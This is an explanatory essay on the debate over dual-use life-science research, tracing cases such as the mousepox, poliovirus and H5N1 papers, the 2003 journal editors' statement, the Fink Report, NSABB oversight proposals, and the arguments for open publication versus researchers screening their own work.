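# Should life scientists screen their own research for misuse? The debate over responsibility, publication and oversight

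## Dual-use research and how it became a question for biologists

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that others could use to cause harm. The usual example in the life sciences is the study of how microbes cause disease, since knowing what makes a virus dangerous can help people design a vaccine or a weapon. Since 2001, biologists, journal editors, security specialists and governments have argued over whether researchers should look for that danger in their own work, whether some results should go unpublished, and who should make the final decision. Most of the early documents in the debate are American, although the experiment that started it took place in Australia.

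The term "dual use" comes from arms control, where it describes civilian technology that also has military uses. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) applied it to biology, using "dual use dilemma" to mean that the same technique can serve human health and help a bioterrorist. Taken literally, that covers almost everything biologists do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which has advised the US government since the mid-2000s, therefore defined a much smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The board's definition, reproduced in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), covers research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture,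 the environment or materiel.

In that definition, "directly" excludes research that would help an attacker only after years of further effort, and "reasonably" ties the judgement to what a competent person could have foreseen at the time. The definition gives no measure for either word, so two honest people can disagree about whether it covers the same project. Ronald Atlas, who was president of the American Society for Microbiology in the early years of the debate, stressed in *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2006) that DURC is work that may need special consideration. The label does not mean that nobody should do the work or publish it.

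### Misuse and accident

Research on dangerous microbes can hurt people in two ways. Someone can steal a pathogen, or learn something from a paper, and use it deliberately. Protecting biological agents and information against this is called biosecurity. A laboratory can also accidentally infect its own staff or let a pathogen escape, and preventing that is called biosafety. The remedies barely overlap. Cutting the methods out of a paper, for example, does not protect a technician with a torn glove. In the American record up to 2017, the National Academies counted one serious biosecurity incident, the anthrax letters of 2001, and very few documented accidents that did serious harm to health. They added that the true number of safety lapses was hard to establish because the United States had no uniform reporting system.

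The two dangers still get mixed together, partly because one experiment can raise both. This happens most with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of this research is uncontroversial. The dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for a category called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A virus that spreads more easily is a hazard if it leaks or if somebody copies it, and critics of such work have often moved from one complaint to the other. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged that the debate had largely switched from biosecurity to biosafety over a decade.

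Even the word "misuse" has no settled meaning. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated US policy on biological and chemical weapons at the National Security Council for eight years, wanted reviewers to consider accidents as well as attacks. In *U.S. Government Public Consultation Meeting on Oversight of Dual-Use Life Science Research*, Harris (2008) supported this by quoting a 2006 National Academy of Sciences report that counted harm by people who are "simply careless or irresponsible" as misuse of the life sciences. That may be sensible policy, but it obscures a useful distinction between accidents and deliberate harm. A researcher may need different knowledge to answer "could someone turn this against people?" than to answer "could this get out?"

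### When screening can happen, and who could do it

A project can be reviewed for possible misuse before it starts, while it is under way, and before publication. Before work starts, a proposal is easy to change or drop. During the work, an unexpected result may call for another review, and at that point usually only the researchers doing the experiment know about it. The last chance comes before publication. A journal article reaches the widest audience, but the National Research Council committee pointed out that colleagues may already have heard the findings in conversation or at meetings. The National Academies also noted that publishing defines success in a research career, which gives researchers a strong reason not to impose restrictions at the end of a project.

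A screener at the publication stage worries about information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. The size of the hazard depends in part on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others and that a paper does not convey. A paper alone gives an attacker less help if using it takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. There are also options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Redaction means publishing a paper with some details removed. Managed access means publishing the findings but giving the sensitive details only to applicants who have passed a check. The 2026 article *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends that institutions and journals review risky manuscripts before submission, and that access to high-risk datasets be tiered.

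The first check is self-screening, in which researchers examine their own planned, ongoing or finished work for ways someone could misuse it. The researcher's institution can also review the work, usually through a committee, as can the funder when it decides on a grant and the journal when it receives a manuscript. Scientists speak of self-governance when they, their institutions, societies and journals control risky research without legal compulsion. External oversight means review by a body that is independent of the researcher and can refuse, change or stop the work. A university committee that can reject research is external to the researcher but still part of the scientific community, and much of the later debate is about whether such a committee is independent enough.

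The state could also screen research, but in the United States its only tool was classification. Shea (2003), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a briefing for Congress, traced this rule to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted unless security required control, in which case the government had to classify the work. Fundamental research was also exempt from export controls, but a project lost that exemption if someone reviewed its results for sensitive information before publication. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused contracts that required such reviews. A university that let an official read a draft could therefore lose a legal protection, which helps to explain why proposals for seemingly mild government checks met such hostility.

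### Mousepox, anthrax and polio

Physicists had met this problem long before. Shea recounted that before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists working on nuclear fission voluntarily stopped publishing their results for fear of helping Germany build a bomb. Biologists had no comparable habit. The United States renounced its offensive biological weapons in 1969, and by the early 2000s, according to the National Research Council, few American biologists knew much about that programme or about security agencies' concerns. Their own precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Suspicion now fell on knowledge itself, but Atlas observed that the rules that grew out of Asilomar dealt with keeping organisms inside the laboratory and let knowledge circulate freely.

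Biologists began to confront the question of dual-use research in 2001, when Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The report caused alarm because mousepox is related to smallpox.

That paper's history matters because people examined the work at all three stages. Before starting, the team submitted its plans to a local biosafety committee and the Australian government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the researchers had mentioned that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely, and Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, recalled that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. When the unwelcome result appeared, Jackson and his colleague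 Ian Ramshaw consulted other colleagues and two authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. Democracy Now! reported in January 2001 that the team decided after internal discussion to end the project and go public. The National Research Council later found that, at the publication stage, both Australian scientific officials and the editorial board of the *Journal of Virology* judged that the paper had merit and on balance provided information needed to fight disease.

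So the researchers did screen their own result, and they decided to publish it. People who later cited mousepox as proof that scientists do not think about misuse overlooked this. The committees are a better target for criticism. They had a faint warning but treated the proposal as a question of containment, as their rules required.

Later in 2001 someone mailed anthrax to US senators and media figures. *Dual-use decision making* reports that 22 people were infected and five died, and it treats the letters and the mousepox paper as the start of the policy debate. The letters were weak evidence for screening research papers. Atlas recalled that government statements pointed to a US-based microbiologist who had obtained an existing strain from a culture collection, and nothing in that account depends on a published discovery. But the suggestion that the attacker was a scientist made the public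 wonder about scientists more than any paper could.

Congress responded first with controls on materials and people. Laws of 2001 and 2002 restricted who could possess the listed pathogens that US regulators call select agents, and required security checks on those who worked with them. These laws did not restrict what scientists could write. National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for biodefence research also rose, by Atlas's figures, from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion a year later. The National Research Council committee concluded that biodefence is "precisely the sort of research likely to pose the most severe dual use dilemmas", so the response to bioterrorism was going to produce more of the papers that people were worried about.

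In July 2002, a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that it had built a working poliovirus from chemically made parts. This worried people because it meant an attacker might not need a natural sample.

This time the reaction was political. According to Shea, Representative Dave Weldon introduced a House resolution criticising the publication. It called on editors and scientists to adopt ethical standards and show restraint, and asked the executive branch to re-examine its policies on classifying and publishing federally funded research. The resolution never left committee. Scientists were divided. *Science* printed a critical letter titled "A Not-So-Cheap Stunt", and its editor, Donald Kennedy, replied that informed scientists saw no security concern worth serious consideration. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan took the opposite view, saying that "Information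 will kill us in the techno-terrorist age", though he was speaking more generally about biological data on the web.

Kennedy's view of the poliovirus paper prevailed, at least among specialists. The National Research Council committee reported that many scientists thought the paper made no great contribution to virology and offered a bioterrorist no obvious advantage. The committee considered the risks "certainly greater" for the mousepox paper and for a 2002 study of why smallpox is more dangerous than the related virus used as its vaccine, but it did not conclude that the journals should have rejected them. By this assessment, the paper that provoked Congress was the least dangerous of the three, which is some reason to distrust public alarm as a guide to risk.

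Meanwhile, some authors had begun to ask the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes the *Journal of Virology*, for permission to leave details out of their papers. The society refused. Atlas told the House science committee in October 2002 that other scientists must be able to repeat an experiment and that articles "must be published intact", even under heightened scrutiny. The society did set up a special review for submissions that dealt with select agents or that a reviewer thought could be misused.

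The government's guidance was inconsistent. According to Shea, a White House memorandum of March 2002 told agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information without defining it. The Department of Defense drafted rules that could have required prepublication review of all the research it funded, then dropped them after protests from universities and some of its own staff. By April 2003 a senior official at the new Department of Homeland Security was reportedly telling scientists and publishers to set their own standards, which they had already begun to do.

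### The journal editors' statement of 2003

In July 2002 Atlas asked the National Academy of Sciences to bring journal editors together. The academy held an open workshop on January 9, 2003, and the next day a smaller group met separately and drafted a text. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) lists 32 names. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that it was released in Denver on February 15, 2003. The National Academies' 2017 report dates the release to 2004, which cannot be right, because a National Research Council report released in 2003 had already discussed the statement.

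Accounts also differ on who signed the statement. Park and Shea both wrote of 32 editors, but only about half the signatories listed a current editorial post. The others included officials from the Department of Energy and the White House science office, a representative of the American Library Association, and scientists. Two of the scientists had a stake in the debate, since Eckard Wimmer had led the poliovirus work and Ariella Rosengard was the lead author of the smallpox study.

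Nearly all the signatories conceded that some information presents enough risk of use by terrorists that nobody should publish it. This led to the statement's most consequential clause, that when an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, the paper "should be modified, or not be published". This was a real change of position for journals committed to openness, and plainly for Atlas, who had told Congress only months before signing that articles must appear intact.

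They left almost everything else open. They wrote of the dangerous information that "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They did not say how an editor should estimate harm, whom to consult, how much danger is too much, what an acceptable modification would look like, or what should happen to a paper after rejection. Their opening commitment was to publish in enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but the details needed for that are often the ones an editor would want to remove. They noted that findings also travel through seminars, meetings and electronic posting, and hoped that journals and societies would encourage authors to communicate responsibly there.

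Scientists disagreed about whether the new reviews were self-censorship or responsible citizenship. Atlas thought the disagreement persisted perhaps because nobody had defined "forbidden knowledge". Fourteen years later, the National Academies reported that there were still no agreed guidelines for when to modify or withhold a paper.

The reviews flagged very few papers. Hagmann (2003) reported in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* that of 14,000 submissions to the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals in 2001 and 2002, two raised concern, and the journals published both with minor modifications. This could mean that dangerous papers are very rare or that reviewers were missing them, and the figures do not show which.

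### The Fink Report

While the editors were meeting, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink was already working on the larger question. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, soon became known as the Fink Report. Sources date it to 2003 or 2004, and both are defensible, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* gives 2003 for its release and the published book is dated 2004. Fink had also signed the editors' statement, which his committee praised as a major step.

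The National Research Council committee concluded that existing rules might keep laboratory workers and their surroundings safe but did not address misuse of the knowledge. No national or international body had the authority, or even an informal responsibility, to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. The committee also took an ethical position that scientific bodies had tended to avoid, holding that biologists have an "affirmative moral duty to avoid contributing to the advancement of biowarfare or bioterrorism". Nobody can guarantee that knowledge will never help an attacker, so the duty is to take reasonable steps, which the committee left the research community to define.

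For the planning stage, it proposed a review procedure based on seven classes of "experiments of concern", all of them work with microbes that could make a disease agent more dangerous or weaken people's defences against it. Work in these classes would be reviewed with no presumption against it. Researchers already had to describe many genetic engineering projects to a local institutional biosafety committee, and about 400 of these committees had registered with the NIH. Researchers would now also state on the form whether they thought the project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would then judge this for itself and weigh the project's benefits against its dangers. It could clear the project or refer it to an enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the NIH's national panel on genetic engineering, and possibly to the NIH director, for permission or refusal. The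 proposal covered universities, companies and government laboratories, whoever funded the work.

At the publication stage, the committee instead wanted scientists and journals to review manuscripts voluntarily, and it opposed a government category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It argued that general rules would be clumsy because these papers have to be judged case by case by people with scientific training. It also argued that vague categories would frighten scientists away from biodefence research, a risk it considered "significantly greater" at the time than that of a dangerous paper slipping through. The case for leaving publication to scientists rested on this comparison, which was an informed opinion and not a measurement.

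The Fink Report proposed only partial self-governance, though people often describe it as self-governance and Atlas called it an effort to mobilise the scientific community "to police itself". Its publication stage was voluntary, but its planning stage gave committees, staffed largely by scientists, the power to refuse an experiment. People who want researchers to govern themselves and people who want someone else to decide have therefore both used the report to support their arguments. The Fink committee acknowledged that a purely American system would give little protection unless other countries adopted it, because the techniques and expertise had already spread across the world.

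### The NSABB and its 2007 proposal

The Fink committee also asked for a permanent national board, to be called the National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense, where scientists and security experts could confer, advise journals on request and keep the list of worrying experiments up to date. The government established the board in 2005, according to the National Academies, and changed "Biodefense" to "Biosecurity" in its name. The board could only advise, not forbid an experiment or a paper, but government departments began sending it contested manuscripts that year.

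The board's larger task was to turn the Fink committee's ideas into a working system. In April 2007 one of its working groups presented a draft, the NSABB's *Proposed Strategies for Minimizing the Potential Misuse of Life Sciences Research* (2007), and in June the board issued its report, the *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*. The framework contained the definition of DURC. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, would first decide whether the work met that definition. Only work that the investigator judged to meet it would go to the institution for a full risk assessment. The board wanted the government to turn the framework into voluntary guidelines, modeled on those for genetic engineering.

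The NSABB's 2007 proposal and the Fink procedure both began with a researcher filling in a form, but Harris, commenting at a public consultation in July 2008, explained how they differed. The Fink committee had asked researchers only to say whether a project met certain criteria and had left the review to others, whereas the NSABB asked researchers to make the substantive judgement themselves. If a researcher wrongly answered no under the Fink scheme, the local committee would still have seen the project, at least where it already reviewed the work for safety, and could have disagreed. Under the 2007 proposal, no one else would have been required to look for potential misuse.

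Harris thought this would "almost certainly" let important research go ahead without review. Most investigators lacked the knowledge to assess such risks alone, and all of them had an interest in seeing their projects proceed, which was "an obvious conflict of interest". The definition was also so general that institutions would apply it inconsistently. Harris distrusted voluntary guidelines because of failures in the model the board had chosen, the committees for genetic engineering. Some institutions that should have had these committees had none. Other committees never met, approved projects in bulk, or kept no records.

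The Fink committee had proposed to build its own system on those same local committees, so their failings count against institutional review as well as against trust in the individual researcher, though Harris did not take the point that far. Harris proposed giving the committees money, staff and legal duties, under mandatory federal regulations and a national body that would inspect them and decide the most consequential cases itself. The US government did not write its own DURC rules until 2012.

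The main positions were in place by the time of that consultation, and they have changed less than the policies have. Supporters of open publication say scientists should publish sound work in full, because openness helps both science and defence, and the blame for misuse belongs to the person who commits it. Supporters of self-screening say researchers understand their work best and know of it first, so they have a duty to look for possible misuse at every stage and to change or withhold the work where the danger is serious. Supporters of independent oversight say an outside body should have the power to refuse permission, because researchers are judging their own projects and everyone else bears the risk if they are wrong.

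## The case for open publication: misuse is the misuser's responsibility

Supporters of open publication protested loudest in the winter of 2011–12. Two NIH-funded teams studying whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could start spreading between people had produced viruses that passed through the air between ferrets. The results caused alarm because H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The NSABB advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without certain details. The virologist Racaniello (2012), in *Science Should Be in the Public Domain*, replied that this advice was "not based on sound scientific principles" and would make it easier to impose highly restrictive rules on research and publication. Palese (2012), in *Don't censor life-saving science*,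 called it unacceptable to control who could see the information.

Supporters of open publication argue that harm comes through someone else's wrongful choice, that researchers cannot foresee how people will use a finding, that open results let others check the work and build defences, and that rules against publishing spread beyond the cases they were written for.

### Someone else's wrongful choice

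A paper cannot hurt anybody until a reader decides to use it for harm. That reader has to form a plan and carry it out, and could stop at any point. Supporters of open publication argue that because this choice is free and wrongful, the blame belongs to the person who makes it. On this view, the author did nothing wrong by publishing, because he or she did not intend the attack or take part in it.

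*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) quotes scientists who held versions of this view. When *Time* ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin objected that the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, said that when a problem is "technically sweet" you solve it first and argue afterwards about what to do with the result.

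The anthrax letters of 2001 fit the argument fairly well. Resnik recounts in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) that the FBI named a suspect in 2008, Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher at a US Army institute, who died by suicide before any trial. If the FBI was right, it would be strange to blame the microbiologists whose papers Ivins had read over his career.

But a duty to take care beforehand is separate from blame for an attack. Douglas compares scientists with arms manufacturers, who also say that they do not intend misuse and are not directly responsible for it. Most people still think a manufacturer should consider what a customer is likely to do with the weapons. They would say the same of a firm whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. The seller has this duty even though the buyer is responsible for the crime. Douglas accepts that the lack of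 intent may weaken the seller's duty somewhat, but not that it removes it.

The comparison is imperfect because a seller can refuse one customer and serve the next, while a journal article reaches everyone at once. A supporter of openness could rightly say that the scientist has no suspicious customer to refuse, but this also means the scientist has to consider the risk before publishing, since nobody can recall the paper. Managed access would let scientists choose their readers roughly as a chemical supplier chooses its customers.

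The argument also covers only deliberate harm. If a pathogen escapes from a laboratory by accident, there is no misuser to hold responsible, so anyone defending a risky experiment needs a different argument to address the risk of accidents.

### Scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour

"Scientific isolationism" is Douglas's term for the view that people may make decisions about science without morally assessing how others are likely to use the knowledge. It often appears alongside what Douglas calls scientific libertarianism, the view that the state and other outsiders should leave scientists wide freedom to choose their aims and methods, but people can hold either view without the other. Libertarianism gives a government a reason not to censor a paper, but it does not help a scientist who is legally free to publish decide whether to do so. Racaniello and Palese mostly attacked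 controls, which is a libertarian complaint, whereas the claim that misuse is solely the misuser's concern is isolationist.

One defence of isolationism is that knowledge has value in itself, whatever anyone does with it. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that scientific work must be done "for itself, for the beauty of science", and pointed out that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. The biologist Jacques Monod wrote of an "ethic of knowledge", which *The ‘ethic of knowledge’ and responsible science* explains as scientists' commitment to objective knowledge as a value, an ethical choice that science itself cannot prove right. Douglas accepts that knowledge has value in itself, but that value would have to outweigh nearly everything else for the uses of knowledge to be irrelevant. Society should then pay for hospitals and schools only so far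 as they help science, which hardly anyone believes.

A more modest isolationism excuses only individual researchers and research groups, leaving governments and funders with the duty to think about uses. A common argument for it is that if one scientist holds back a result, another will soon publish it. Douglas doubts this. In January 2012 a group of flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible, and the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. A delay of that length might be enough to prepare new rules or defences. The example is better evidence about researchers acting together than about one person acting alone. Douglas also suggests that joining a group that wrongfully enables misuse can be wrong even if one's own contribution makes no difference, as some people think about personal carbon emissions. That reply is weaker because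 it assumes that the group is doing wrong, which supporters of open publication deny.

The best argument for modest isolationism appeals to a division of moral labour, in which society often gets better results by giving different moral tasks to different people. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves it to the legal system to see that trials generally end justly. A doctor does the best for each patient, while a health service decides how to share out scarce treatments. The political philosopher John Rawls similarly proposed that institutions keep the distribution of goods fair so that individuals can pursue their own aims. In science, a public body would assess how people might use research, and scientists would pursue the truth within its rules. This would avoid duplicate assessments and give the job to people with security and ethical expertise, who could assess whole kinds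 of research at once.

Douglas still thinks the argument fails. The scheme excuses scientists only if the public body considers misuse, and in 2014 it mostly did not. Research ethics committees looked at how a study treated its participants, and their remit generally did not include misuse of the results. Studies without human participants usually had no ethics review at all. Most funders considered a project's good uses but not its bad ones.

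Douglas argues that even with good regulators, it would be better to ask scientists for a quick check in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe. The check would take little effort and might prevent something terrible. So isolationism can at most justify researchers in ignoring possible uses in most of their work. It can't justify this in dual-use research of concern, where the danger is clear and severe.

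A further difficulty is that the division of labour excuses scientists from worrying about misuse only to the extent that somebody else is checking. This defence of isolationism therefore depends on the sort of regulator that libertarians about science tend to resist. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does set up an independent body to review proposals that might amount to DGOF research, but principal investigators must also make the first determination themselves, attest to it in writing, and keep evaluating the work while it runs. This resembles the shared arrangement Douglas preferred, though it requires far more of researchers than a quick check.

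### Foreseeing how people will use a finding

Researchers starting a project do not know exactly what they will find. Even once they have a result, they cannot tell who will read it or what those readers will want. Knowing that would require "extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors", according to *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*. If so, any assessment of future uses is guesswork that takes time away from science.

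Douglas replies that an uncertain forecast can still be useful. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to get from a finding to a weapon and evidence that some group wants such a weapon than when there is neither. A government deciding whether to let its arms makers supply rebels in a civil war faces similar uncertainty, and nobody thinks it may therefore ignore what the rebels will do. To reduce the work involved, scientists could take advice from a specialist agency or use simple rules of thumb.

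The argument is also weakest once there is a manuscript, which is when supporters of open publication most need it. By then the researchers know what they found, and only its uses remain uncertain. People who favour openness also make forecasts whenever they say that a paper will help vaccine developers. If scientists can predict benefits well enough to win a grant, it is hard to see why they should be excused from considering harms. Harms may well be harder to predict, since attackers do not announce their plans.

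Reviewers can avoid some of the guesswork by asking about biology before motives. Under the U.S. Government policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers still have to judge whether the outcome could seriously harm society. The argument from uncertainty does limit blame, because a researcher who could not reasonably have foreseen a misuse has not neglected a duty. The NSABB's definition of DURC already reflects this limit, since it covers only what one can reasonably anticipate.

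### Checking results and building defences

The argument from the benefits of openness is stronger than the other three because it does not depend on ignoring the danger. Publishing full methods lets other scientists repeat an experiment and find its mistakes. It can also help public health laboratories recognise a dangerous virus in nature and prepare for it, so withholding the details hurts defenders as well as attackers.

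Many scientists took this view of the H5N1 papers. Kraemer and Gostin wrote in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (2012) that these scientists regarded the findings as essential for spotting threatening variants early. In *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, the virologist Barclay similarly argues for studying how animal viruses might come to spread among people, so that health systems can prepare. Barclay also wants funders, regulators and researchers to agree on global guardrails for such work.

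In a similar case in 2005, *Nature* published genetic information about the 1918 influenza virus, and *Science* published a study of the reconstructed virus that aimed to explain why the pandemic had been so deadly. People worried that the papers might help someone bring the disease back. According to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, the authors, the editors and the NSABB all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, though late objections from US officials nearly stopped publication.

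Philip Campbell of *Nature* explained to a National Academies committee in 2016 why partial publication was not an easy compromise. Four years earlier the journal's editors had decided, as a general policy, not to remove key findings from papers or share those findings only with selected readers. Campbell said that taking out data or methods prevents peer review and later research. It was also unclear who would hold the missing information, who would control access to it, and how a university could keep it confidential. Young scientists might avoid a field where they could not be sure of publishing their work and getting credit for it.

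These are good reasons to be wary of redaction, but the practical problems might be solvable. In the H5N1 case, the US government promised to share the methods and conclusions with scientists who needed them, and Kraemer and Gostin thought this would preserve much of the scientific value. Whether redaction is worth the trouble depends partly on how much a paper helps an attacker, which is a separate factual question. Someone who argues that openness does more good than harm is already weighing one against the other, so they are no longer a scientific isolationist and could, in principle, find a paper whose publication would do more harm than good.

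Science has never been completely open. Companies keep trade secrets, governments classify weapons research, and physicists once voluntarily stopped publishing on fission. These exceptions show that openness is not an absolute rule, but an exception for biology would still need its own justification.

### How restrictions spread

Racaniello's worry about precedent is plausible. A rule prompted by two alarming papers has to describe a category of research, and the description is likely to be vague. Officials and university lawyers then interpret it cautiously, because they expect more trouble over a dangerous paper that is published than over a useful one that is never written. Researchers who can't tell whether the rule covers their work may move to safer topics.

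Some history supports this. In the early 1980s the US government used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences attended by foreigners. Physics Today reported in January 1987 that several professional societies had protested and that a few had censored themselves. In 2003 the Treasury told a large engineering society that its journals could send papers from sanctioned countries for peer review but needed a licence to edit them. Kraemer and Gostin point out that this restriction had nothing to do with what the papers contained.

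The rules on risky biology have also come to cover more research. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 listed agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The 2026 policy drops the list of agents and applies to work with any disease-causing microbe, if the work could lead to one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter government oversight, thinks it is uncertain enough to turn out either too loose or too strict. Still, the policy withholds federal money from dangerous research and does not ban papers. It says only that journals "should consider" setting up procedures to review them.

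The US government has relaxed restrictions as well as imposed them. The Treasury reversed its editing rule in 2004. In 2008 a senior Pentagon official told defence agencies not to put security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, after complaints that such restrictions had increased since 2001. But FAS reports that another official later issued a nearly identical instruction, which suggests that the problem, or at least concern about it, persisted. These events support writing narrow rules and giving scientists a way to challenge them. They are much weaker evidence against a scientist choosing to leave something out when no rule requires it. Narrow rules also have a drawback, since speakers told the National Academies that the old lists covered harmless projects and missed worrying ones.

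### Classified or unrestricted

A 1982 study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the flow of American technology to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration responded to the disputes of the early 1980s with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive made classification the means of controlling federally funded research, and required agencies to consider it before awarding a grant and periodically afterwards. An article in Physics Today welcomed the decision and called it "intolerable" for scientists to have to choose between academic freedom and a reputation for loyalty.

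The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and critics noticed at once that this exception left room for other controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called it a loophole through which the administration was again "shaking the reins of control".

In biology, the directive has favoured full publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that the H5N1 papers had to be either published in full or classified under the directive, and that classification was impractical because the work was done in an unclassified setting. Journals have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more information about safety and security precautions.

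The export rules that made universities wary of prepublication review also give researchers a reason to publish. According to the National Academies, researchers can escape the Commerce Department's controls by releasing unrestricted work to the public, whatever it contains. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the committee, warned that tougher export rules might lead scientists to publish quickly and avoid a security review.

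Some scientists think the choice between secrecy and full openness is too crude. Michael Imperiale and David Relman reminded the committee that the Corson study had described a grey area where some restriction might be suitable, including researchers voluntarily withholding information. Imperiale argued that the United States had lost the technological lead it had in 1985, and suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. Others at the workshop replied that other countries now fund and publish such research too, and that working out what is dangerous and acting against it would be better than relying on secrecy.

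The 2026 policy does not mention the directive, but it requires researchers whose projects go to the new review body to follow a plan for reducing risk. The plan can include notifying journals before submitting a paper and other "information sharing management". If an agency used such a plan to keep findings out of a paper, it might violate the directive. The agency could reply that the policy falls under the exception because it cites a statute, but the policy does not settle whether it does.

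### The First Amendment and freedom of research

The constitutional protection is harder for an administration to change. The First Amendment covers scientific expression, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which block publication in advance. Kraemer and Gostin concluded that the government could have violated the amendment if it had forced the journals to withhold the H5N1 papers, whether by law or by threatening to cut off funds. The government instead made a request, which was lawful because the journals were free to refuse. In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had refused the health department's request not to publish a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply.

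The protection has limits. A scientist with a security clearance must keep properly classified findings secret, though a publisher who obtains them lawfully can usually print them. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court held that a vague appeal to "security" could not justify stopping newspapers from publishing classified documents. Yet in 1979 the government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about building a hydrogen bomb, even though the information was already public. The order lapsed only after the article had appeared elsewhere. According to the National Academies, the government has also won the free-speech cases brought against its arms export rules, sometimes narrowly.

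Grants are the least settled area. The government does not have to fund anyone's research, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions it cannot make people give up their free speech in return for money. In 1991 a federal court applied this doctrine in favor of Stanford University, which had objected to an NIH contract that required approval before the university published preliminary results on artificial hearts. But the Supreme Court has upheld other conditions on public money, and Kraemer and Gostin found the doctrine "hard to decipher". When they wrote in 2012, no court had directly decided whether a grant could restrict research that was sensitive but unclassified. They thought the main questions were whether the information posed a genuine security risk and whether the restriction was the least severe one that would work. They preferred review by research institutions to legal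 compulsion.

All this makes a good case against government censorship, at least in the United States, but a much weaker one for the claim that scientists need not think about misuse. A right to publish protects people from interference, but they can still use it badly, just as they can legally say many things they ought not to say. Journals are free to reject papers, and authors can choose to leave things out.

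Some of the resistance to self-screening seems to come from treating a duty to weigh risks as a duty to suppress results. *Nature*, which has a policy against redaction, shows that a journal can weigh risks without suppressing results. Campbell told the National Academies that the journal had sought a technical assessment of the dangers of six papers in 2015 and 2016, and had rejected none of them because of the risk. A supporter of open publication can accept checks like these without giving up much. It is harder to say what should happen when a check finds a serious danger, though the editors who signed the 2003 statement had already conceded that some papers should not be published.

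## The case for researchers screening their own work

People who want researchers to screen their own work start from the fact that only the researchers see everything that happens between the proposal and the finished paper, including the results they decide not to write up. Funding officials see the proposal, and journal editors see the paper.

In *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Himmel (2023) describes the first-hand knowledge of scientists and technicians as essential for assessing and managing the risks of their research. Himmel proposes adding the individual scientist as a fourth level to an earlier decision framework by Jonathan Tucker, which covered research groups, institutions and governments.

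The advantage of researchers screening their own work is greatest when a result surprises everyone. The committees had finished their review by the time the mousepox result appeared, so it was up to the researchers to raise the alarm.

Researchers can also look for dangers that no rule mentions. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a student team in the 2018 iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, that was developing a way to break down electronic components for recycling. The students realised that somebody could use it to destroy working equipment, and they and their advisers took steps to prevent this. No list of dangerous pathogens would have covered the project. The students had some prompting, however, because iGEM had told entrants from the start to use the life sciences responsibly.

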